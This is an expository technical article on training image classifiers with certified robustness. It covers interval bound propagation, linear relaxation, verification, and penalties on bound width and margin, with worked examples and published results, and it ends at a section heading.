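# Training neural networks with penalties on the width of certified bounds

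## How a network's outputs can be bounded

A certified bound on a neural network is an interval that provably contains the value of a neuron or an output for every input in a given set. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the intervals that take the least computation tend to be too wide to prove anything useful. Researchers have therefore added a penalty to training that grows with the width of the intervals, or that shrinks as the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones grows. They hope to get a network that still answers correctly when its input changes slightly, and whose robustness a computer can prove in reasonable time.

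Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. A nonlinearity separates each linear layer from the next. It is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others.

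### Surviving an attack and having a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ordinary network trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, misclassified 0.65% of the test images. When an attack could shift each pixel by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99.57%.

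A change to the input usually counts as small if it moves each coordinate by at most a fixed perturbation radius ε. The allowed inputs then form a box centered on the original input x, with sides of length 2ε. A classifier is robust at x if it gives the correct class at every point of the box.

Attacks search the box for a mistake. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the point back into the box whenever it leaves. If PGD finds a mistake, the network is not robust at x, but PGD can miss a mistake that exists. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that their network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts at ε = 0.1, although an exhaustive search of the same box found a perturbation that the network classified as a two. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards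 Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst loss in the box, and reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the worst loss falls.

The gap has misled people in practice. Some defences hide the gradients that an attack follows without fixing the model's mistakes, a failure known as gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of complementary attacks, lowered the reported robustness of many models that had looked reliable.

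A proof shows that no point in the box produces a mistake, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes attack and verification as approaching a network's true robustness from above and below, respectively. A verifier has to reason about the whole box at once because there are too many points to test one at a time. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its box has 2^784 corners alone.

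### Interval arithmetic, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to do this. It carries an interval for each neuron through the network, one layer after another. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r, half the interval's width. At the input the centre is x and every radius is ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

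new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The second line follows from asking how far a weighted sum can stray from its central value. It strays furthest when each input moves as far as it may in the direction that its weight favours, and then each input adds the absolute value of its weight times its radius. The lower and upper bounds are centre minus radius and centre plus radius. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the interval after it runs from the ReLU of the lower bound to the ReLU of the upper bound. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

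A ReLU can be in one of three states over the box. If its input interval lies above zero, the neuron is always on and outputs its input unchanged. If the interval lies below zero, the neuron is always off and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and acts as a linear function over the whole box. If the interval contains zero in its interior, the neuron is unstable and may be on for some allowed inputs and off for others.

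The procedure can be carried out by hand on a small network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases. Both layers use the weight matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]], so one neuron in each layer adds its two inputs and the other subtracts the second input from the first. In this example, the input is x = (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.1.

The hidden centres are 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, since |W| removes the minus sign. The hidden intervals are therefore [1.0, 1.4] and [0.6, 1.0]. Both lie above zero, so both ReLUs are stable and leave the intervals unchanged. In the second layer, the centres are 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and both radii are 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The outputs lie in [1.6, 2.4] and [0, 0.8]. The lowest possible first score, 1.6, exceeds the highest possible second score, 0.8, so the network provably predicts the first class everywhere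 in the box.

With ε = 0.5 the hidden centres stay at 1.2 and 0.8, but the radii grow to 1.0. The intervals become [0.2, 2.2] and [−0.2, 1.8]. The second interval contains zero, so its neuron is now unstable, and the ReLU changes its interval to [0, 1.8].

### Why the boxes grow

The output intervals at ε = 0.1 are valid, but twice as wide as they need to be. With both hidden neurons on, the two layers together double each input, since the first output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and the second is 2x₂. The true ranges are therefore [1.8, 2.2] and [0.2, 0.6], with radius 0.2, while IBP gives 0.4. For two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) gives the exact radius as |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP radius as |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, which prevents positive and negative terms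 from cancelling.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simple example of the same loss of information. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic places x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always zero. The interval for each x is correct, but the computation does not keep track of the fact that both are the same x.

The first layer of the small network turns the square of allowed inputs into a diamond, and IBP draws an upright box around it. No allowed input produces the hidden values at the corners of that box. For instance, reaching the corner (1.4, 1.0) would require x₁ = 1.2, but x₁ can be at most 1.1. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes such neuron values as feasible individually but not jointly. IBP passes the whole box through the second layer, so the next box has to enclose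 the images of these unreachable corners too, which is called the wrapping effect.

IBP's overestimate compounds with depth. In a linear network with ten copies of the same matrix, an input radius of 0.1 would grow to 102.4 under IBP, although the true radius is 3.2. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, derived the growth for random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. With n neurons per layer, IBP multiplies the radius by roughly √(2n/π) at each of the k layers, or by that factor to the power k in total. The radius of the smallest box containing the true outputs grows by the factor only once, regardless of depth. For 100 neurons the factor is about 8, so after five layers IBP overstates the radius some 4,000 times. The result is asymptotic in n, and the layers of a trained ReLU network are not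 random rotations, but it shows that IBP's bounds can blow up even without large weights or nonlinearity.

### Linear relaxation and complete verification

The cure for lost dependencies is to remember them. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier values instead of by two constants. Stable ReLUs are already linear and need no approximation. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the output h lies below the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph,

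h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

and above both h = 0 and h = z. CROWN, the best-known method of this family, keeps one lower line for each neuron, substitutes the lines backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain, and evaluates the result over the box.

At ε = 0.5, the second hidden neuron of the small network has l = −0.2 and u = 1.8, so its output h lies between the lines h = z and h = 0.9z + 0.18. The network's second output is the first hidden value minus the second. The first is at most x₁ + x₂ and the second is at least x₁ − x₂, so the output is at most 2x₂, which reaches 1.4 at the edge of the box. IBP gives 2.2 because it combines the highest first hidden value with the lowest second one. The other bounds follow in the same way.

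| Bounds at ε = 0.5 | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0.2, 4.0] | [−1.6, 2.2] |
| Linear relaxation | [1.0, 3.1] | [−0.7, 1.4] |
| Exact range | [1.0, 3.0] | [−0.6, 1.4] |

Linear relaxation usually gives narrower intervals than IBP and takes more computation, but IBP's intervals are sometimes narrower. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with IBP, then verified them with both IBP and CROWN, a linear relaxation method. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP failed to verify 10.68% of the test images, compared with 65.26% for CROWN. One possible reason can be seen in the small network, where the lower line h = z gives the unstable neuron's output a lower bound of −0.2, while IBP gives a bound of zero, the lowest value a ReLU can output.

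Both methods are sound, meaning that they never certify a false claim, but they are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to certify a true one. When the output intervals overlap, as they all do in the table, the user cannot tell whether the network makes a mistake or the bounds are loose. Complete verifiers can settle the question, given enough time. One approach encodes each ReLU with an on/off variable and uses a solver for mixed-integer programs. Another, branch and bound, starts with bounds that are quick to compute. If they are too loose, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Each case has one fewer nonlinearity, so its bounds are tighter, and the procedure splits again wherever they are still too loose.

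In the small network, a single split is enough. When the second hidden neuron is on, x₁ is at least x₂ and the outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂, so the first output is never below the second. When the neuron is off, both outputs equal x₁ + x₂. At the allowed input (0.5, 0.7), both are 1.2. The first class's lead therefore falls to zero inside the box, and no tighter bounds could have certified a positive lead.

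Splitting also makes verification slow. With k unstable neurons there may be 2ᵏ cases, and the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no one expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. Current tools are therefore heavily engineered to avoid splits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place among 13 tools. It tightens CROWN-style bounds by gradient ascent, feeds the on/off decisions of branch and bound back into the bounds, and adds further constraints called cutting planes. For some smaller networks it uses mixed-integer programming. Each competition problem has a time limit, and a tool that exceeds it scores nothing on that problem, so even a complete algorithm may not return an answer in a particular run. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*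 (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes hard instances as often infeasible within reasonable computing budgets.

Even tight bounds may not hold for a deployed network, because a verifier normally reasons in exact real arithmetic while the deployed network runs in floating point, where even the order of additions can matter. In double precision with downward rounding, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), who give this example in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour changes with such details, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs. Since they had to plant that behaviour deliberately, the result seems most worrying where the supplier of a network may be hostile. Small discrepancies also matter when no one is hostile. In VNN-COMP 2026, a counterexample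 whose outputs met the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned its tool full points, but the organisers did not let it overturn another tool's proof.

### Training on the interval worst case

Gowal and colleagues turned IBP from a way of checking networks into a way of training them. For a training example with correct class y, they take the output intervals and form a vector of worst-case scores ẑ(ε), with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The loss is

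L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y),

where z holds the ordinary scores, ℓ is the cross-entropy and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fitting the data and resisting perturbations. No allowed input need produce all the scores in ẑ(ε) together, so the second term is at least as large as the true worst loss in the box. PGD training errs in the opposite direction. Interval arithmetic is also differentiable almost everywhere, which means that the usual gradient methods can lower this loss like any other.

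In the small network at ε = 0.1, with the first class correct, the ordinary scores (2.0, 0.4) give a cross-entropy of 0.18 and the worst-case scores (1.6, 0.8) give 0.37. With κ = 1/2, the training loss is 0.28. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by subtracting the two classes' scores symbolically and bounding the difference, instead of bounding the last linear layer separately, so that shared terms cancel. Here the difference is twice the second hidden value, so it is at least 1.2, whereas subtracting the output intervals guarantees only 0.8.

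The loss does not work at full strength from the start, because the intervals are very loose early in training and, in large networks, can explode from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary training, at κ = 1 and ε = 0. After a warm-up, they raise ε linearly to its target while lowering κ linearly to either 0 or 1/2, whichever works better. On MNIST the ramp takes 10,000 of 60,000 training steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it takes 50,000 of 100,000, and the target ε is 10% larger than the radius at which they later test the network. In their MNIST experiments at ε = 0.4, no network trained without the gradual increase of ε exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is about what a network would get by always answering with the same digit.

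According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best-performing methods of certified training are still based on IBP, despite its loose bounds. Researchers judge these methods by their clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct class everywhere in the box. Many papers instead report the verified error, which is one minus the certified accuracy.

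Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues evaluated an IBP-trained network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Its clean accuracy was 70.16%, and it withstood PGD on 54.91% of the test images. IBP alone certified 44.12%. A mixed-integer solver, given ten minutes per image and backed by linear programming when it timed out, certified 50.02%. They counted any image that neither method could settle as an error. The true robust accuracy lies between 50.02% and 54.91%.

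## Width, margin, worst-case loss and tightness

Interval bounds on a classifier's scores can be narrow, can guarantee that the correct class scores well above the others, and can lie close to the true range of the scores. A training penalty may improve one of these properties without changing the others, so each needs its own measure.

### Width and slack

The bound width of a neuron or an output is its upper bound minus its lower bound, Δ = u − l. The simplest case is an affine score w·x + b, which a single linear layer computes. IBP's rule for linear layers gives it a radius of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁ for short, so its width is

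Δ = 2ε‖w‖₁.

Neither the input nor the bias appears in this formula, but the sum has one term for every input coordinate, so the width tends to grow with the number of coordinates. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the width is 15.7. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this growth to explain why many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a score. They trained a logistic regression, which has a single affine score, to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

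For an affine score, IBP returns the exact range. In a deeper network the width has two parts:

bound width = width of the true range + slack.

The true range depends only on the function the network computes, while the slack also depends on how the layers represent that function and on the bounding method. In the small network of the previous section, at ε = 0.1, the first output has an exact width of 0.4 and an IBP width of 0.8, so half of the IBP width is slack.

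A width penalty can reduce either part. If training halved the weights of the second layer, the outputs would become x₁ and x₂ instead of 2x₁ and 2x₂, and the IBP width would fall to 0.4 because the function had changed. Training could also reach 0.4, and lower the penalty by the same amount, without changing the outputs anywhere in the box. If the first layer passed both inputs through unchanged and the second layer doubled them, the network would still compute 2x₁ and 2x₂, and IBP would bound it exactly.

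Tightness distinguishes the two cases. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* defines it as the width of the narrowest valid interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. The small network has a tightness of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Halving the second layer leaves it at 0.5, and the rewritten network has a tightness of 1. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead use "tightness" for the width itself in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*.

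The ratio requires the true range, which takes a lot of computation to find for a ReLU network, so *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* also defines a local tightness. It compares how fast the two intervals grow as ε rises from zero, with every ReLU fixed in its state at x. In the small network, the local value is 0.5. At ε = 0.5, where one neuron is unstable, the exact ratio is 2.0/3.8, or about 0.53. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the local value differed from the exact ratio by at most 0.5% on average for ε up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

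### Certified margin

The clean margin over a rival class j is the correct class's score minus j's score at the unperturbed input. The certified margin is a lower bound on the same score difference over the whole box. If the certified margin is positive for every rival class, the network provably predicts the correct class for every input in the box.

In the small network at ε = 0.1, with the first class correct, subtracting the separate output intervals gives a certified margin of 0.8, while the symbolic subtraction that Gowal and colleagues use gives 1.2. Their method merges the subtraction into the last layer, so the score difference becomes a linear function of the last hidden values. The weights of that function are the correct class's row of the last weight matrix minus the rival's row, here (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2).

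The gain comes from the first hidden neuron, which adds the same amount to both scores and so cannot change the lead. Separate intervals do not account for this, because the lower bound on the first score sets the neuron to 1.0 while the upper bound on the second sets it to 1.4, and it cannot take both values at once. In general, suppose a hidden neuron with interval radius r feeds the two scores with weights a and b. For this neuron, separate intervals subtract (|a| + |b|)r from the margin, and merging subtracts only |a − b|r. By the triangle inequality, merging never gives a worse bound. It improves the bound by 2r times the smaller of |a| and |b| when the weights have the same sign, and by nothing when their signs differ. For the first hidden neuron, the improvement is 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, the whole gap between 0.8 and 1.2.

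The gap can determine whether a certificate exists. As long as both hidden neurons stay on, the certified margin is 1.6 − 8ε with separate intervals and 1.6 − 4ε with merging. IBP can therefore certify the prediction for ε below 0.2 with separate intervals and below 0.4 with merging. At ε = 0.4 the box reaches the point (0.6, 0.6), where the scores tie, so no method could certify the prediction at that ε or above.

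In a deeper network, the slack from earlier layers remains after merging. Gowal and colleagues measured a small but consistent improvement from merging, most visible in models with limited capacity. The step is still in use. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) folds the score difference into the last layer before computing IBP bounds, and Kaulen and colleagues define the goal of IBP as computing lower bounds on the score differences.

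*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves that a continuous classifier gives the correct class everywhere in the box if and only if the exact lower bound on every lead is positive. Exact bounds on the separate scores are not always enough to decide this, because the score intervals can be wide and overlap even when the correct class leads throughout the box. Suppose the small network added 100 times its first hidden value to both outputs. At ε = 0.1, the IBP intervals would become [101.6, 142.4] and [100.0, 140.8], each with a width of 40.8 and a tightness of 0.99, and even the exact intervals would overlap almost entirely. But the extra term cancels in the lead, so merging would still certify a margin of 1.2.

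### Worst-case loss

The worst-case loss combines the certified margins into one number. If mⱼ is the certified margin over rival j, the cross-entropy at the worst outputs that the bounds allow is

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)),

with the sum over all rivals. In the small network at ε = 0.1, merging lowers it from 0.37 to 0.26.

A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees a certificate, because the sum of exp(−margin) over the rival classes is then below 1, so every margin is positive. The reverse does not hold when there are several rivals. With ten classes and a certified margin of 1 over each of the nine rivals, the loss is 1.46 even though the prediction is certified. Larger margins therefore continue to reduce the loss after the prediction is certified.

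### Networks with narrow bounds and no use

A network that returns the same scores for every input has a bound width of zero, but it is right only for inputs that belong to the one class it always predicts. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, its verified error is 99.9%. Gowal and colleagues treat a bound as vacuous at that level. Their own IBP-trained network reached a verified error of 93.87% at ε = 1/255 on a version of ImageNet with small images.

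Part of a network can also become constant. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training leaves many ReLUs always off, because those neurons have narrower bounds than the others. Too many of these dead neurons limit what the network can represent. A width penalty needs to be combined with a term that rewards correct answers, and even then the balance between the two matters.

For a hidden neuron, the interval's position matters as well as its width. Tsay (2026) points out in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* that a narrow interval can straddle zero, which leaves the ReLU unstable, and that a wide one can lie entirely on one side. A complete verifier must consider both states of a neuron whose interval is [−0.01, 0.01], but only one state if the interval is [5, 50].

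Rescaling the last layer changes the width without affecting any certificate. Multiplying every last-layer weight in the small network by ten changes the output intervals at ε = 0.1 to [16, 24] and [0, 8]. The width rises from 0.8 to 8 and the merged margin from 1.2 to 12. The true range and the IBP interval grow by the same factor, so the tightness stays at 0.5, and IBP certifies the prediction at the same radii as before. Dividing the weights by ten would cut a penalty on output width by 90%, also without changing the tightness or the certified radii.

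The widths of hidden intervals have the same weakness. ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so a network without biases computes the same function if its first-layer weights are halved and its second-layer weights are doubled. In the small network, this narrows the hidden intervals from 0.4 to 0.2 and leaves the output intervals unchanged. Comparing the hidden widths of two networks therefore gives little information unless their weights are on a similar scale.

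### When narrow bounds are enough

Width does imply a certificate when it is small relative to the clean margin. The clean score of the correct class lies somewhere in its interval, so inside the box the bounds allow it to fall by at most its own width, Δ_y. The rival's score can likewise rise by at most Δⱼ. It follows that

certified margin ≥ clean margin − (Δ_y + Δⱼ),

and the prediction is safe from rival j whenever the clean margin exceeds the sum of the two widths.

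This test is cautious and can fail even when the bounds certify the input. If all ReLUs are stable, the intervals are centred on the clean scores, so each score can move by at most half the width of its interval. In the small network at ε = 0.1, the clean margin is 1.6 and both widths are 0.8. The test just fails because the margin equals the sum of the widths and does not exceed it. But each score can move by at most 0.4, so the margin can drop by at most 0.8, which leaves a certified margin of 0.8. An unstable neuron can shift the centre of an interval away from the clean value. At ε = 0.5, the second hidden neuron outputs 0.8 on the clean input, but its interval after the ReLU is centred on 0.9.

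Some researchers replace the width at one radius with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a quantity changes with the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, gives a margin certificate based on this constant. If the lead over rival j changes by at most Lⱼ per unit of input change, it stays positive for every perturbation of size ε as long as the clean lead exceeds Lⱼε. In the small network, the lead is twice a ReLU applied to x₁ − x₂, so it changes by at most 4 when each coordinate moves by up to 1. The clean lead is 1.6, so the certificate holds for ε below 1.6/4 = 0.4, the same limit that merging gave.

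*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) states a version for perturbations measured by their ordinary Euclidean length. If L bounds how far the whole vector of scores can move per unit of input change, the prediction is safe within a distance of

(clean margin) / (√2 L).

The factor √2 covers the case in which the movement lowers the correct score and raises the rival's by equal amounts. The small network has L = 2, so the safe distance is 1.6/(2√2), or about 0.57. This is exactly the distance from the input to the line x₁ = x₂, where the two scores tie.

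These ratios do not change when the last layer is rescaled, because rescaling multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. That makes them a better guide to robustness than the margin alone. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, note that a larger margin between scores need not move an input further from the decision boundary, because the scores may vary rapidly near the boundary. They therefore use a lower bound on the distance to the boundary in the training objective. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a network has a small Lipschitz constant but such small margins that its certificates are correct but cover only radii close to zero.

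### How the gradients differ

The worst-case loss depends on one end of each interval, while a width penalty depends on both. With separate intervals and two classes, the loss is ln(1 + exp(u₂ − l₁)) when the first class is correct, where l₁ is the first score's lower bound and u₂ is the second score's upper bound. The table gives the derivatives of this loss and of a penalty λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂) for the small network at ε = 0.1. Gradient descent raises bounds with negative derivatives and lowers those with positive derivatives.

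| Bound | Loss, first class correct | Loss, second class correct | Width penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score, lower | −0.31 | 0 | −λ |
| First score, upper | 0 | 0.92 | λ |
| Second score, lower | 0 | −0.92 | −λ |
| Second score, upper | 0.31 | 0 | λ |

Only two of the four bounds enter the worst-case loss, and the label determines which two. The loss gradient is smaller when the first class is correct because the bounds already certify that class, and it would be below 0.01 at a certified margin of 5. The width penalty tightens all four bounds with gradients of equal size, whatever the label or the certified margin. In practice the bounds share the network's weights, so a step that moves one bound usually moves the others too.

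Logistic regression shows the contrast in its simplest form. With a label y of 1 or −1, the loss at the worst point of the box is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The term ε‖w‖₁ is half the score's width, and it sits inside the loss. A width penalty adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ outside the loss, so it is the same as L1 weight decay, which penalises the absolute values of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the effect of the inner term can fade once the model is confident enough, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even when the margin is good. In their tests of both approaches on deeper networks for MNIST, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large and left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but brought no benefit. That experiment penalised weights in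 one layer and did not compute certified bounds for the whole network, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues that the fading has a drawback, because the inner term artificially increases the margin between classes and risks overfitting, whereas weight decay errs towards underfitting. It also notes that Goodfellow and colleagues reported no experiment with weight decay on the logistic regression model itself.

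Scale makes both gradients harder to interpret. Suppose that training the small network on its single input could change only a common factor c on the last layer. At ε = 0.1, the merged margin is 1.2c and the two output widths add up to 1.6c. The worst-case loss falls as c grows, so without a width penalty c would increase without limit. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the optimum is c ≈ 1.6, and for λ ≥ 0.375 it is c = 0, which makes the network constant. IBP certifies the prediction up to a radius of 0.4 for every positive c.

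## Penalties on interval width inside the network

The worst-case loss in IBP training depends only on the bounds at the last layer, so a hidden layer gets no direct signal to keep its own intervals narrow. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, added one. Their loss is

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y) + Σₖ ‖uₖ − lₖ‖².

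The first two terms are the usual IBP training loss. In the third, lₖ and uₖ are the lower and upper bounds of the neurons in layer k, so the sum covers the squared bound widths of the whole network, including the outputs. Linear maps and ReLUs count as separate layers, so a hidden neuron contributes its squared width both before and after the ReLU.

The formula has no coefficient in front of the penalty. In the small network of the earlier sections, at ε = 0.1, the hidden widths are 0.4 and the output widths 0.8, so the penalty is 4 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.92, about seven times the IBP training loss of 0.28. The ratio could be far greater in an image classifier with tens of thousands of neurons. The paper's plots of hidden widths show a sum of mean squared differences, so the code may average over the neurons of a layer where the formula adds them. Reproducing the results requires knowing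 which version was used, because the choice changes the strength of the penalty by orders of magnitude.

Morawiecki and colleagues expected an improvement for two reasons. First, the penalty sends gradients directly to every hidden layer, which should steady early training. Second, keeping the earlier intervals small should make it easier to keep the final ones small.

### Training speed and final error

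They tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with the three convolutional networks that Gowal and colleagues had used. Unless an experiment required a change, they kept the schedules for ε and κ that had been tuned for plain IBP.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the verified error after 100 epochs (passes through the training set) was over 20 percentage points lower with the penalty than without it, at a similar clean error. On SVHN at the same radius, the difference was about 20 points after 50 epochs and about 10 after 100. With the large network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, plain IBP quickly reduced the clean error to about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs. The penalised loss reduced the verified error steadily.

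When ε was raised 2.5 times faster than in the original schedule on MNIST at ε = 0.4, plain IBP failed to converge, while training with the penalty still worked. In runs where plain IBP converged, it also brought the widths of the hidden intervals under control, although its loss does not directly penalize them. The widths never settled when it failed to converge.

These results concern the middle of training. By the account of Morawiecki and colleagues, the increase of ε on CIFAR-10 takes 150 epochs, so a comparison at epoch 100 comes before either method has trained at the full radius. The errors at the end of training are much closer:

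| Data set and network | Clean error, IBP | Clean error, with penalty | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, medium | 18.88% | 49.29% | 100% | 61.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, large | 40.55% | 52.04% | 65.89% | 63.89% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4, small | 2.62% | 7.24% | 20.74% | 21.31% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4, medium | 1.66% | 1.91% | 17.50% | 16.53% |
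| MNIST, ε = 0.4, large | 1.66% | 1.62% | 15.01% | 15.58% |
| SVHN, ε = 8/255, small | 26.60% | 36.10% | 60.87% | 53.97% |
| SVHN, ε = 8/255, medium | 36.58% | 21.55% | 55.95% | 54.32% |
| SVHN, ε = 8/255, large | 20.00% | 42.62% | 52.37% | 59.16% |

Plain IBP certified nothing with the medium network on CIFAR-10, which looks like a failed run. In the other seven rows, the penalty lowered the verified error four times and raised it three times, for an average fall of half a point. It raised the clean error in five of the seven. With the large CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the verified error by 2 points but raised the clean error by 11.5. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs. On SVHN, the penalty helped the small network by 7 points and hurt the large one by about the same amount, which suggests that the spread may be large.

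Morawiecki and colleagues suspected that the large network overfitted, because the penalty makes it learn quickly and the schedule then trains it for too long. The penalty may also have been too heavy. It is a sum without a coefficient, so it grows with the size of the network, and the clean error of the penalised CIFAR-10 networks also rises with size, from 47.22% for the small one to 49.29% and then 52.04%. The test errors alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

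The small network also gave the lowest verified error on CIFAR-10, 60.12%. This figure needs caution because, two years later, Shi and colleagues reported a higher error, 65.03%, at the same nominal radius and still claimed to outperform the best published results for their architecture. Image scaling may explain the discrepancy. Morawiecki and colleagues normalised each colour channel, which stretches the pixel values. If they applied ε = 8/255 after that step, their perturbations were smaller than those in papers that measure ε on the scale from 0 to 1.

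Morawiecki, Spurek and colleagues (2020) published a shorter version under the same title, which keeps the experiments on speed and stability but omits the table of final errors. The evidence does seem stronger for speed and stability than for final error. Shi and colleagues later found other ways to address speed and stability. They reached their result in 160 epochs with a new weight initialisation, batch normalisation (which rescales the values in each layer) after every linear layer, and extra penalties during the warm-up only.

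### The gradient of a width penalty

The penalty acts on the weights through IBP's rule for linear layers. If neuron j has weights Wⱼᵢ and its inputs have radii rᵢ, then

rⱼ = Σᵢ |Wⱼᵢ| rᵢ, and so ∂rⱼ/∂Wⱼᵢ = sign(Wⱼᵢ) · rᵢ,

where the sign is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. Gradient descent on the radius therefore moves every weight towards zero, at a speed that depends on the uncertainty of the input it multiplies and not on the size of the weight. L1 weight decay also moves weights towards zero regardless of their size, but it does so at one speed for all of them.

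In the first layer, where every incoming radius is ε, the width penalty is equivalent to an L1 penalty on the weights, as in logistic regression. In later layers, the width penalty shrinks weights on neurons with wide intervals faster than weights on neurons with narrow ones. It does not shrink weights on neurons that are always off, because the incoming radius is zero.

Squaring the widths, as Morawiecki and colleagues do, adds a factor. With Δ for the width, the derivative of Δⱼ² is

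2Δⱼ · sign(Wⱼᵢ) · Δᵢ,

so the pressure is greatest on neurons whose intervals are already wide. While no ReLU changes state, all widths are proportional to ε and this gradient is proportional to ε². At half the target radius, the penalty pulls a quarter as hard. It is zero at ε = 0 and grows with the radius, which may be why it works without a schedule of its own.

Depth adds an indirect cost, because an interval in one layer widens the intervals in the next. Suppose that the penalty is the plain sum of the widths, with each hidden neuron counted once, and that all ReLUs are on. Let cⱼ be the amount by which the whole penalty grows when neuron j's interval widens by one unit. Then

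cⱼ = 1 + Σₖ |Wₖⱼ| cₖ,

where k runs over the neurons of the next layer and c = 1 at the outputs. In the small network, each hidden neuron feeds both outputs with weights of size 1, so its c is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. At ε = 0.1, the penalty has a slope of 2ε × 3 = 0.6 for each first-layer weight and 0.4 for each second-layer weight. Plain L1 would treat all eight weights alike.

The recursion also affects which layers matter at the start of training. Shi and colleagues calculated the factor by which the average width grows from one layer to the next in an untrained ReLU network. With Xavier initialisation, a common way of drawing the initial weights, the factor is √n/4 for a layer with n inputs per neuron. In one fully connected layer of their experiments, n was 32,768 and the factor about 45. With a penalty on squared widths, a neuron after such a layer contributes roughly 2,000 times as much as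 one before it, so most of the penalty's early gradient comes from the widths after that layer. Shi and colleagues' initialisation scales the random weights so that the factor is 1.

### Switching neurons off

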